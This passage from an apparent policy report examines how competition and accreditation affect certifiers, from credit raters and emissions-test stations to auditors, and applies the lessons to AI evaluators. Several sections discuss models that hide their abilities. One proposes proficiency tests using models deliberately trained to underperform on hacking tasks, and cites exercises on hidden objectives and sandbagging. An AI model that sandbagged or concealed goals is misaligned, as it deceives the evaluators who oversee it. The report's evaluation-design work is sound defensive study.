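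It may also matter who the newcomer is. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government ratings from 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. DBRS appeared relatively lenient, so the older agencies evidently did not always copy a lenient rival. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study of insurance companies' ratings, in which the arrival of a second agency improved the information. Overall, the evidence makes it plausible that competition lowered the quality of corporate ratings, but it doesn't support a general rule that competition lowers quality.

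### Emissions tests in New York

Vehicle testing provides many more observations, and the certifiers all sell the same certificate. In New York State, private garages, petrol stations and dealers test whether cars' emission controls work. The state fixes the price of a test, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere at the time of the study, so a station can attract customers by passing their cars but not by charging less.

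The test fee is small compared with the cost of repairs. Service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost an estimated $2,200 a year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

The cars in the study had an onboard computer that records faults. A mechanic can erase the record just before the test, but the car then shows that some sensors have not had time to check the engine. The rules allowed two unready sensors on cars from model year 2000 or earlier and one on newer cars, which made it easier to pass older cars fraudulently.

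Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010 and counted the other stations within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) of each one. Each additional nearby station was associated with a pass rate 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points higher, depending on how they adjusted for location and for the car's age, mileage and model. Since only 7% of cars failed, this is equivalent to at least one in every hundred failures becoming a pass.

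Pass rates alone can't show fraud, because cars near busy clusters of stations might simply be in better condition. Several comparisons point to competition as the cause:

- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of city governments and utilities, did not become more lenient when they had neighbours. They had no customers to lose.
- The effect was larger for the older cars, whose results were easier to manipulate.
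- It was small for luxury cars, whose owners seldom change stations.
- New stations responded to competition more strongly than established ones. They had few regular customers and couldn't offer a low introductory price.

However, nobody retested the cars, so the study cannot give a false-pass rate or prove that any particular station cheated. Companies also choose where to open stations, so competition may not explain all of the difference. The effect of one extra neighbour is also modest. Earlier studies, mostly of an older type of test, estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. If the rate in New York was similar, most of the leniency had little to do with having one more competitor nearby. But a station with no neighbour within two blocks still has rivals a short drive away, so the study probably understates the overall effect of competition.

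In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The next year, according to Automotive Fleet (2011), police arrested four inspectors accused of issuing more than 7,000 certificates for vehicles that nobody had tested. One dishonest inspector can evidently issue many certificates before anyone notices.

Other states avoid this kind of competition. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, counted 27 states that licensed several private firms, 11 that ran their own stations, one that did both and one that licensed a single private firm. Staff at a state-run station have less reason to please drivers, but they can still take bribes, and service can be slow.

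### Ships that changed their certifier

Classification societies set technical rules for ships' hulls and machinery, inspect the ships, and certify those that comply. They began as a service to insurers. In 1760 underwriters who met at Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London set up a register that graded ships. Shipowners thought its grades unfair and started their own register in 1799. Both registers lost money, and they merged in 1834 into what is now Lloyd's Register.

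A ship without a class certificate has trouble getting insurance or cargo, and many governments also rely on classification societies to carry out official safety inspections of ships under their flag. Today the shipowner chooses and pays the society, so if one society demanded expensive steel repairs, the owner could ask another to take the ship. The industry calls this class hopping.

The best-known disaster involving a transferred ship is the sinking of the *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker that broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The Italian society RINA had taken over the ship from the French society Bureau Veritas in 1998. French courts later convicted RINA, the oil company Total, and the ship's owner and manager of a pollution offence. Ships change societies for many reasons, so the transfer by itself doesn't prove that the owner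 was looking for leniency. But the case showed how much depended on what the new society learned from the old one.

The International Association of Classification Societies, whose members certify more than 90% of the world's cargo tonnage, agreed in the 1990s on rules for ships that switch societies. After the tanker *Erika* sank, the EU wrote similar rules into law for the societies it recognises. The old society must give the new one the ship's full history and tell it about overdue inspections, unfinished repairs and restrictions on the ship. The new society can issue certificates only after the overdue work is done.

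A shipowner can still leave a strict classification society, but gains much less by leaving because the demand for repairs goes with the ship. The rule doesn't help if the old society was too lenient to record the defect. An owner can also sometimes move to a society that hasn't accepted the rules, if the owner can find insurers and ports that will tolerate this.

The EU added supervision to cover the first gap. The European Commission assesses each recognised society at least every two years, using inspections by the European Maritime Safety Agency. Since 2009 the Commission has been able to fine a society up to 5% of the relevant turnover, which is a more believable threat than withdrawing recognition from a society that certifies thousands of ships. Port inspectors also detain unsafe ships, and European authorities publish how each society's ships perform.

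Oil spills from tankers have fallen a great deal since the 1970s. Double hulls became compulsory and navigation improved over the same decades, so not much of the decline can be credited to the transfer rules.

### Why kosher certifiers compete to be strict

In all these markets, clients benefit from a lenient certifier. Kosher food is different because many shoppers want the certifier to be strict. A shopper can't tell by looking at a biscuit whether its ingredients and the machines that made it meet Jewish dietary law, so the manufacturer hires an agency to inspect the factory and prints the agency's symbol on the package.

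The American kosher market once had many certifiers and widespread fraud. Lytton, a law professor, cites a 1925 estimate that more than half of the meat sold as kosher in New York City was not kosher. *Kosher* (Lytton 2013) describes price-fixing, racketeering and murder in the early trade. Today more than 300 private certifiers operate, and Lytton considers the system reliable.

According to the Jewish Review of Books' *Chopped Herring and the Making of the American Kosher Certification System*, before kosher agencies put their own symbols on packages, customers did not know which rabbi had supervised the food, and often no rabbi had. A rabbi therefore gained little from being careful. The symbols let customers prefer one agency to another, and a scandal then hurt the agency responsible.

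A fairly small group of customers does much of the checking of kosher food. The Regulatory Review's *Could Kosher Certification Improve Food Safety and Nutritional Labeling?* (2013) reports Lytton's account of how the 8% of kosher consumers who are religiously observant and eat only kosher food often find mistakes, alert the agencies and warn one another. Food Safety News (2013) gives the example of a product labelled dairy-free that lists dairy as an ingredient. Other kosher consumers benefit from this checking.

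Manufacturers care about these customers because certification increases food sales. A market analyst cited in Lytton's Cato Institute article attributes 2% to 20% of a typical product's sales to it. Manufacturers would lose those sales if their agency's symbol lost its value, so they have a reason to leave a lax agency.

The agencies also check one another, because one agency's mistake can spread to another's products. A factory that makes certified biscuits, for example, may use oil that another agency has certified. According to The Forward's *In Kosher, We Trust?*, five agencies hold 80% of the kosher certification market, and The Jerusalem Post notes that the largest has a near-monopoly in American meat and poultry. This concentration may also make certification more reliable, because a large agency has many clients to lose. It is hard to say how much of the reliability comes from competition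 and how much from the size of the main competitors.

Lytton's evidence also differs in kind from Becker and Milbourn's and Bennett and colleagues', because it is a history of one market without a measured false-pass rate. Customers can spot a wrong label at home, but they can't see whether a factory changed its frying oil when no inspector was there. Many customers and certifiers also share a religious commitment, and few other markets have anything similar. Lytton himself acknowledges in *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (2014) that competition sometimes leads certifiers to lower their standards.

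### What separates the two outcomes

| Market | Who chooses and pays the certifier | How mistakes come to light | What happens to an unfavourable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex securities | The issuer | Defaults, sometimes years later | The issuer can keep it private |
| Corporate bonds | The issuer, but two agencies rate nearly every bond anyway | Defaults, often many years later | The two agencies publish it |
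| Emissions tests | The car owner | State audits | The state has a record, but the owner can retest elsewhere |
| Ships | The shipowner | Port inspections and accidents | The old society informs the new one |
| Kosher food | The food maker | Watchful customers and other agencies | The law doesn't require disclosure |

In every row, whoever wants the certificate chooses and pays the certifier, so this arrangement can't by itself explain why kosher certification works better. Kosher shoppers can reject the symbol of an agency they distrust, which limits the food maker's choice of agency. A driver who wants to pass an emissions test has no such customer to satisfy. WHYY reports that Lytton blames the failure of mortgage ratings before the 2008 financial crisis on the final buyers not paying for them, but shoppers don't pay kosher agencies either.

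Payment by users may still help. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which competition improved the work of stock analysts, whom investors pay indirectly. But analysts also make short-term predictions, so investors soon learn who was wrong. Because analysts have both advantages, the comparison can't show which matters more.

Mistakes have to reach someone who cares about them and can act. Neighbours who breathe the exhaust of a car that should have failed its emissions test didn't choose the testing station and cannot trace the pollution back to it. With kosher food, the person who discovers a wrong label is usually a would-be buyer.

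### Disclosing failed and abandoned assessments

Requiring developers to disclose every verdict makes shopping for a certifier much less useful. In the earlier example, a developer that asks two certifiers and needs only one pass has a 65% chance of being compliant if it gets a certificate. If it had to publish both verdicts, readers could tell more from the same work by the certifiers. Developers with two passes would have a 94% chance of being compliant, and those with one pass and one failure would have a 17% chance.

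In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three main rating agencies to agree that issuers would pay them in advance, whatever the rating. Bolton and colleagues conclude that this removes an agency's reason to inflate a rating but leaves issuers free to shop for the best one. The researchers therefore also want every rating an issuer requests to be public. They warn that an agency that has already been paid may put less effort into the analysis, and that someone may have to supervise its methods.

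A company can also shop for a certifier without receiving a bad verdict, by talking to several first and hiring the one that sounds most accommodating. American rules for accountants try to address this. When a public company changes its auditor, it must disclose the change within days, report recent disagreements with the old auditor, and file a letter in which the old auditor states whether it agrees with the company's account. The company must also disclose certain earlier consultations with the new auditor, such as a discussion of what opinion the auditor might give.

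For AI, a similar rule could require a developer to register each assessment before it begins, naming the assessor, the model and the scope. If the assessment ended early, both sides would have to give the reason. Many reasons would be innocent, such as a staff shortage, a security problem or a cancelled model, so a single abandoned assessment would mean little, but three for the same model would deserve an explanation.

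The main drawback of a rule that exposes every bad result is that developers might order fewer tests, including trial audits that let them find and fix faults privately. The rule could exempt private tests, but only if the developer declares them private at the start and never cites them as evidence of safety. Otherwise, a developer could wait for the results and then call the failures private.

### What this means for AI developers and their customers

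AI developers choose their assessors and usually pay them. In Illinois they will have to publish a redacted audit report, but a developer that dismissed its auditor before the report existed might have nothing to publish.

Shopping among frontier evaluators is nevertheless difficult now, because there are so few. An evaluator with a waiting list also risks less by being honest, because another developer will take the place of one that leaves. Competition raises *s*, the chance in the honesty condition that a truthful report loses the evaluator a client, and spare capacity among rivals makes it easier for that client to leave. Adding evaluators would therefore make shopping easier as well as shorten the queue. It is still worth doing, but ideally after disclosure rules are in place.

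Once developers can choose among certifiers, they could have a strong incentive to shop for a favorable result. Frontier evaluations resemble ratings of complex securities more than ratings of ordinary bonds, because two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model is hiding its abilities. The more they disagree, the more a developer gains by asking both.

A developer can also make its evaluation easier, even without a lenient certifier, by choosing a narrow assessment under the accord or a narrow scope for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

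Customers could probably punish lax certifiers of some AI products, as kosher consumers do. A company that uses an AI agent to answer its customers will notice if the agent gives away private data, and it may remember who certified the agent. Large buyers and insurers could protect other users by putting pressure on certifiers, as observant consumers do for occasional buyers of kosher food, especially if they compared incidents across certifiers.

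To judge a certification, customers would first need to know who issued it. Developers often advertise that they meet ISO/IEC 42001 and name the certifier further down, if at all. Customers then see the same label whether the certifier was careful or careless. Developers could easily display the certifier's name and the certification's scope next to every such claim.

Customers are unlikely to do much to keep standards high for catastrophic risks. A business that buys a model to write software gains nothing directly from the model's refusal to help with a biological weapon, and may prefer a model with fewer restrictions. Most victims of an attack would have had no part in the purchase. Independent researchers can test released models and compare their results with the evaluator's report, but they can't examine models that a developer uses only internally.

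Bodies that train and credential individual auditors can compete in the same way. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, warn that these bodies might lower their requirements to offer credentials faster and more cheaply. They propose that governments set minimum requirements for training and credentials. This would exclude the least competent auditors, but it would not stop a competent one from being lenient. New York's testing stations were licensed and had a detailed procedure to follow, but they still passed more cars when they had more competitors.

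## How accreditors supervise certifiers

A licence shows that a certifier was competent when it applied. An accreditor also comes back every year to watch the certifier work, which should make it harder for standards to slip as demand or competition grows. But accreditors mostly check how a certifier works, and rarely check whether its verdicts were right. A certifier can follow its procedures for years and still miss a fraud, as the PIP breast implant scandal showed.

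### Which standard applies to whom

ISO and IEC publish separate standards for accreditors and for each kind of body they accredit.

| Standard | Whom it governs | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditors | ANAB |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Schellman |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The same certifiers, when they audit AI management systems | Schellman |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A body that certified a particular AI system |
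| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | An evaluator that measured a model's abilities |

ISO/IEC 17025 would probably suit frontier evaluators best, since they measure things. It requires a laboratory to show that its methods work and to know how uncertain its results are.

### From application to accreditation

ANAB's procedure for management-system certifiers is fairly typical. The certifier first describes its legal status, staff, locations and the kind of certification it wants to offer, as ISO (2017) requires in every application for accreditation. ANAB then checks whether it has assessors who know the subject, announces the application on its website and takes comments for 30 days.

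Next, an assessor compares the certifier's written procedures with the standards. Before ANAB visits the certifier's office, the certifier must also have audited itself and taken at least one client from application to a draft certificate. A new certifier therefore needs a first client willing to go through this process without knowing whether the certifier will be accredited.

ANAB then watches the certifier's auditors carry out a complete audit of a real client. International rules in IAF's *Witnessing Activities for the Accreditation of Management Systems Certification Bodies* (2019) require accreditors in general to watch audits. ANAB sends one assessor for each auditor, so it would need six people to watch a team the size of METR's at Anthropic. A client that refuses to let ANAB watch loses the right to a certificate with ANAB's symbol, and other ANAB-accredited certifiers may not give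 it one if it switches to escape the visit.

The assessors are only allowed to observe. If an auditor accepts a vague answer about a serious incident, the assessors can fault the auditor but can't question the client. The auditors also know that ANAB is watching, so they will probably work more carefully than usual.

The assessors recommend a decision, and a separate committee makes it. The British accreditor, UKAS, also leaves the decision to someone who took no part in the assessment, according to PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a study for the UK's communications regulator. PUBLIC says the whole process takes 6 to 12 months, or longer for large organisations.

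### Surveillance, complaints and suspension

ANAB first returns to the certifier's office after about six months, before its yearly visits begin. It can add visits if it has reason for concern, such as many complaints, a possible conflict of interest, or growth in the certifier's business. Including growth is sensible, because a certifier with a sudden rush of clients is especially tempted to shorten its audits. However, ANAB does not have to make the extra visits, and it would need enough assessors to do so.

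ANAB classifies each fault it finds as major or minor. A major fault raises significant doubt about the credibility of the certificates. For a major fault, the certifier has 30 days to explain the cause and plan a fix, and 60 days in total to show that it has made it. For a minor fault, it has 90 days. An outside complaint can start the same process if the evidence supports the complaint.

A certifier that doesn't repair a major fault faces suspension. Normally a panel of three committee members hears the certifier and ANAB for half an hour each and then decides. A suspended certifier can't issue new accredited certificates, but it must continue the regular audits of its existing clients so they don't lose their certificates because of its mistakes. Suspension usually lasts at most six months. If ANAB withdraws the accreditation, the certifier must hand over its client list within five days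 and try to recall its accredited certificates within 90 days. In cases of fraud, ANAB also has the other accreditors notified. Even then, it suspends the certifier for at least 30 days before withdrawing accreditation, according to ANAB's *Termination or Withdrawal Due to Fraud, Concealment, False Information, or Intentional Violation*.

In this procedure, ANAB does not repeat any audit that the certifier did alone. Accreditation can therefore lower the rate of false passes caused by ignorance or sloppy procedures, but it does less about a certifier that knows the rules well, follows them when observed and is lenient with its clients the rest of the time.

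### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

The general standard for management-system certifiers was written for every industry, from food to aerospace, so ISO and IEC added rules for AI in 2025. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) gives the newness of the market as the reason for its detailed rules on staff competence. The main additions in ISO's text are these:

- A certifier may not advise its clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It may point out where a client could improve, but it may not recommend a specific solution.
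- It may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name.
- Each auditor needs at least four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of training in auditing.
- A certifier may use individual outside experts, but it may not subcontract part of the audit to another organisation.
- It needs insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to its clients' revenue.
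- Before an audit, it must ask what confidential material the client will withhold. If it can't do an adequate audit without that material, the audit has to wait until the client grants access.
- The certificate must state that it does not authorise labels on products.

The standard also has a binding annex on how to calculate audit time. A shortage of auditors encourages shorter assessments, and the annex partly prevents this because certifiers can't shorten audits just because they are busy.

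The ban on subcontracting makes clear who is responsible for the verdict. It would also stop an accounting firm from handing the difficult part of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit to a specialist organisation, although the firm could hire the specialists individually. The insurance rule might be a problem for small certifiers, since a client like Google has revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars.

One year of work with AI may be enough experience to audit a management system, but it is far too little to judge whether a model is hiding its abilities. ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't say that a year is enough for that, but a reader who sees that a developer's auditor is accredited for AI might assume the auditor can make that judgment.

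### What TÜV Rheinland did not look at

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. For years it filled most of the implants with a cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. Throughout, it held a valid certificate for its quality system from TÜV Rheinland, a large German notified body.

TÜV Rheinland reviewed the documents for PIP's quality system and the design of the implants. It visited the factory eight times between November 1998 and March 2010 and always gave advance notice, so PIP's staff had time to hide the industrial silicone. It never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that unusually many implants were rupturing.

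A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But if there were signs that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim, because nobody had shown that TÜV Rheinland had such signs at the time. In another case in 2020, the same court held that patients could in principle claim damages from a notified body that neglected its duties.

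French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest civil court annulled the reversal in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

Closer supervision of TÜV Rheinland could have caught the fraud only if the supervisors had questioned the procedure itself. An assessor who joined one of the eight visits would have seen qualified auditors review the right documents in a tidy factory, and the rules didn't clearly require the auditors to do anything else.

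The EU changed both the procedure and the supervision. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers without warning at least once every three years and take samples for testing. To catch frauds like PIP's, it also recommended that they compare how much raw material a company had bought with how much product it had made. The 2017 medical device regulation made unannounced visits compulsory, but only once every five years.

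Since 2013, experts from other member states and the Commission have taken part when a national authority assesses a notified body. A national authority may hesitate to fail a company that employs many people in its country, and foreign experts have less reason to hesitate. These joint assessments contributed to the fall in the number of notified bodies, and so to the delays for medical devices described earlier.

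Comparing quantities might work for AI too. A developer's computing records show roughly how many large training runs it made and how much computing it used for safety tests. An auditor could compare these records with the developer's own list of models and tests. If a developer reported a month of testing but its records showed only a few hours' worth of computing, the auditor would know to investigate the testing further.

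### How the PCAOB inspects audit firms

American audit firms have a more intrusive supervisor than most certifiers. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which reviews audits that firms have finished. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years.

PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) shows how PCAOB inspectors choose which audits to review. They reviewed parts of 64 Deloitte audits, including 48 chosen because of a risk, such as a client with complicated accounts, and 12 chosen at random. A special team chose the other four to study particular topics. In three of the 64, all chosen for risk, Deloitte had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

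The PCAOB calls this a Part I.A deficiency. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, compare the rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
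| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These percentages don't show what share of all a firm's audits were deficient. Inspectors pick the audits, and the parts of each audit, where they expect to find problems, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But they may also miss deficiencies in the parts they don't read.

The random selections ought to give a fairer picture, but there are too few of them. Even if one in ten of Deloitte's audits had been deficient, a random sample of 12 would have included no deficient ones 28% of the time.

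A deficiency also doesn't mean that the auditor's opinion was wrong. None of the three cases at Deloitte led to a corrected opinion. PCAOB inspectors see only the auditor's files and what the company has published, not the company's books, so they can usually judge only whether the auditor had good grounds for its opinion. The back-checkers in Gujarat, by contrast, repeated the measurement itself. The deficiency rate is therefore not a false-pass rate, although a firm with a high deficiency rate has probably passed more accounts that it should have questioned.

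#### Did audits really improve so much?

The combined rate for the four largest firms fell from 20% to 8% in one year. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) estimates that the rate would have been between 14% and 17% if the earlier improvement had continued at the same pace, and puts the chance that luck alone explains the drop at 1 in 14,000. The post suggests that the PCAOB's board, or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed.

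The evidence for this is indirect. The four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier, and firms have a right to contest findings before publication. CLS Blue Sky Blog admits that the theory builds one speculation on another. The PCAOB also warns that its results may not be comparable from year to year, because it changes which audits and topics it reviews.

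The PCAOB still finds fault with many audits. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found problems in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they reviewed in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before. But many of those auditors are small firms with little political influence, so the PCAOB could still be treating the largest auditors more gently.

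Outsiders can't tell from the published rate alone whether the industry is behaving better or the inspector is being more lenient, just as they can't judge a certifier by its pass rate. The PCAOB could help by publishing how many proposed findings it dropped after a firm objected, but the law keeps that part of the process confidential. The law also keeps the PCAOB's criticisms of a firm's quality control private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a good reason to fix them, but leaves their clients uninformed in the meantime.

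#### The PCAOB's legal position

The PCAOB's position is weaker than it was two years ago. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. The SEC also approves the PCAOB's budget, which it cut by 9.4% to $362.1 million for 2026 (SEC, 2026).

The PCAOB's power to punish auditors has been in doubt since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that people can demand a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties against them for securities fraud. Kramer Levin's *Audit Watchdog's Future At Risk After Supreme Court's SEC Ruling* pointed out that the same reasoning could be worse for the PCAOB, which holds its hearings in-house and cannot bring such cases in federal court. Plotnick (2026), in *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy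 Win*, reports that a federal district court ruled for the PCAOB in one such challenge, *Doe v. PCAOB*, on September 30, 2026. A higher court could still disagree.

*Reading Between the Lines* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a new group at the SEC that will investigate auditors, and suggests that the SEC could replace the PCAOB as the main enforcer. The PCAOB, however, seems to intend to keep enforcing. In November it reorganised its enforcement staff into five units, one of them called the Super Intelligence Unit, according to *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026).

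Illinois will probably require only five to ten frontier audits a year, so an inspector of AI auditors could review part of every audit, while the PCAOB has to rely on a sample. The inspector would be just as exposed as the PCAOB to changes in its budget and leadership.

### Proficiency testing

Laboratories can check their results more directly through proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and compares their measurements. ISO/IEC 17025 requires accredited laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where possible, and ISO/IEC 17043 covers the organisers of proficiency tests.

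The usual measure is the *z*-score:

*z* = (laboratory's result − accepted value) / permitted standard deviation

Suppose a water sample contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre and the organiser allows a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory that reports 11 gets a *z*-score of 1, and one that reports 13.5 gets 3.5. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A laboratory that scores below −3 or above 3 has to find out what went wrong.

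The organiser can set the accepted value from how it prepared the sample or from the average of the laboratories' results. The first method is better when it is available, because a mistake that all the laboratories make will also affect their average.

Laboratories also tend to take more care when they know a sample is a test. In the 1980s, researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control sent disguised urine samples to 13 drug-testing laboratories. The laboratories missed many drugs and did much worse than on samples they knew were tests. An open proficiency test therefore shows how well a laboratory can perform, and a disguised test is needed to show how well it usually performs.

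### An example with planted abilities

An organiser could do the same for AI evaluators by planting a property in a model and sending them the model to test. For example, it could take a model that solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks and train it to solve only about 25% unless the tester finds a way round this training. Eight evaluators would then get identical copies, the same computing budget and two weeks to find out how well the model can hack.

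Six of the eight evaluators report scores between 55% and 63%, and the other two report 26% and 31%. With a permitted standard deviation of five percentage points, the first six have *z*-scores between −1 and 0.6, and the other two have −6.8 and −5.8. These two measured the model's behaviour accurately but didn't notice that it was underperforming. If six evaluators had made that mistake and two had not, an organiser that relied on the average would have marked the two good evaluators as the outliers, so the organiser needs to know the right answer in advance.

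An accreditor can't very reliably tell a good evaluator from a bad one by testing it on a single model, because a bad evaluator may succeed by luck. The table compares an evaluator that misses 20% of planted abilities with one that misses 60%, the two false-pass rates used earlier.

| Planted models | Needed to pass | Passes if it misses 20% | Passes if it misses 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 40% |
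| 5 | 4 | 74% | 9% |
| 10 | 7 | 88% | 5% |

With ten models the test separates the two quite well. The organiser also has to include models without any hidden ability, or an evaluator could pass by reporting one in every model. With ten of each and a day and a half per model, the exercise would take an evaluator six weeks, as long as a whole assessment in the earlier queue example, and would still leave too little time per model to find anything well hidden. It would be more practical to send out three or four models a year and add up the results over several years.

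Researchers have already run similar tests. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, failed. In a later exercise at Britain's AI Security Institute, testers could not reliably identify the models that their colleagues had trained to underperform. An accreditor that got such a result would know not to accredit anyone for that task yet.

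Planted abilities may be easier or harder to find than ones that arise on their own, so a good score is only rough evidence of how an evaluator would do on a real model. Because the organiser will send out many copies of the test model, it should plant a harmless ability that is as hard to find as a dangerous one. In the most realistic test, a developer would submit the planted model as if it were a normal product. But evaluators now work closely with a few developers, so they would probably notice something odd.

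### Joint tests by national AI institutes

Several governments' AI institutes have tested the same models together, mainly to improve their methods. Nobody scored the institutes against a known answer.

In the first exercise in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, several languages, and its tendency to make up facts not in a text. They found that seemingly small differences in method could change the results. For instance, two institutes can use the same questions but word the instructions differently, or disagree about whether a half-right answer counts.

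A second exercise, published in 2025, compared how safely two models answered in ten languages. Institutes mostly worked on the languages they knew best, so it is hard to tell whether a different result comes from the language or from the institute. An AI model helped grade the answers, and its grades sometimes differed from those of human reviewers. A third exercise tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of private data and hacking, and the test settings again affected the scores.

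So the results agreed only as far as the institutes had agreed on the details beforehand. Competent institutes can disagree like this. Chemical laboratories also disagreed widely before they had common methods and reference samples, and comparisons like these helped them find out why. But if government institutes testing the same model for the same purpose can get different results, two commercial evaluators can too, which makes certifier shopping possible.

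### Accrediting a method that keeps changing

An accreditor needs a stable method to check. If a laboratory measures lead by a known method, an assessor can review the method, watch someone use it and compare the result with a reference sample. A frontier evaluator may have invented its most important test last month and may replace it when the next model comes out. Accreditation takes 6 to 12 months, so the evaluator could stop using a method before the assessors finish checking it.

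Other fields have met a milder form of this problem. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, notes that constantly changing products are hard to certify and that more detailed certifications tend to go out of date sooner. PUBLIC warns that long reviews can leave a scheme in draft for years and that the scheme may then need another review almost at once. It prefers general principles to detailed rules for new technologies. General principles keep a scheme up to date, but they give an assessor fewer specific requirements to check an evaluator against.

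An accreditor could accredit only the parts of an evaluator's work that stay the same. It could check whether the evaluator protects the models it receives, keeps complete records, repeats its runs often enough and reports how uncertain its results are. These practices matter, and careless evaluators get them wrong. Readers may take the accreditation as approval of the experimental tests too, so the certificate would have to list clearly the tests it covers.

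Laboratory accreditors also offer a "flexible scope", which lets a laboratory introduce new methods of a certain type without seeking approval each time. The accreditor checks how the laboratory decides that a new method works. For an AI evaluator, this could mean showing that it tries each new test on models with planted abilities before using it on a client's model. A flexible scope seems the more promising approach, but the accreditor's assessors would need to understand frontier evaluation well enough to recognise a poor trial, and few people do.

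### Who checks the accreditor

Accreditors are supervised mostly by other accreditors. A team from several countries visits an accreditor, checks it against ISO/IEC 17011 and watches its assessors at work. If the accreditor passes, the other members of the international arrangement treat its accreditations as equivalent to their own. A company can then use a certificate from one country to seek acceptance in others (IAF/ILAC, 2013).

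Peer evaluators know the job well, but they have reasons to be lenient. Their own accreditor will need a good report from its peers in a few years, and failing a large accreditor would cast doubt on thousands of certificates at once. Accreditors also get part of their income from fees paid by the certifiers they supervise, so they lose income when they expel one, just as a certifier does when it expels a client. ANAB can suspend a certifier that hasn't paid an invoice after 90 days, which is normal business practice.

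EU law limits competition among accreditors. Since 2010, each member state may have only one national accreditation body. That body must not seek profit or compete with certifiers or with other member states' accreditors. A certifier normally has to apply to the accreditor in its own country. Germany had to merge several accreditors into one to comply. Under the AI Act, a member state may ask its national accreditor to assess and monitor the notified bodies for high-risk AI.

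In the United States, ANAB, IAS, A2LA and other accreditors compete, and a certifier can also apply abroad, as BSI's three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 show. A certifier that finds one accreditor too strict can therefore try another. ANAB's rules allow a certifier that has lost its accreditation to move its existing certificates to another accreditor, if that accreditor will accept them. Accreditors warn one another about fraud, which limits this switching, but the warnings don't cover a certifier that was merely careless.

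Nobody seems to have measured well whether competing accreditors are more lenient than single ones, so the case against competition rests mainly on what happened when certifiers competed. The case against a single accreditor is that every new certifier has to go through it, as in the defence suppliers' scheme, and that if it is too lenient, nobody can compare its decisions with another accreditor's.

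Proficiency tests would help whether there were one accreditor or several. If several accreditors sent the AI evaluators they had approved the same models with planted flaws, anyone could see whether one accreditor's evaluators missed more flaws than the others. If there were only one accreditor, the results would still show whether the evaluators it approved could find the flaws, provided that someone else organised the tests and published the scores.

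## Designs proposed for AI evaluators

Before an accreditor can supervise AI evaluators, somebody has to decide who may become an evaluator, who pays evaluators and who can remove them. California has begun to settle these questions by law, and researchers have proposed several other arrangements. Most of these proposals rely on private evaluators but differ on how the government should control them. All the arrangements are too new to have a record, so experience in other sectors is still the best guide to how they would work.

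### Regulatory markets

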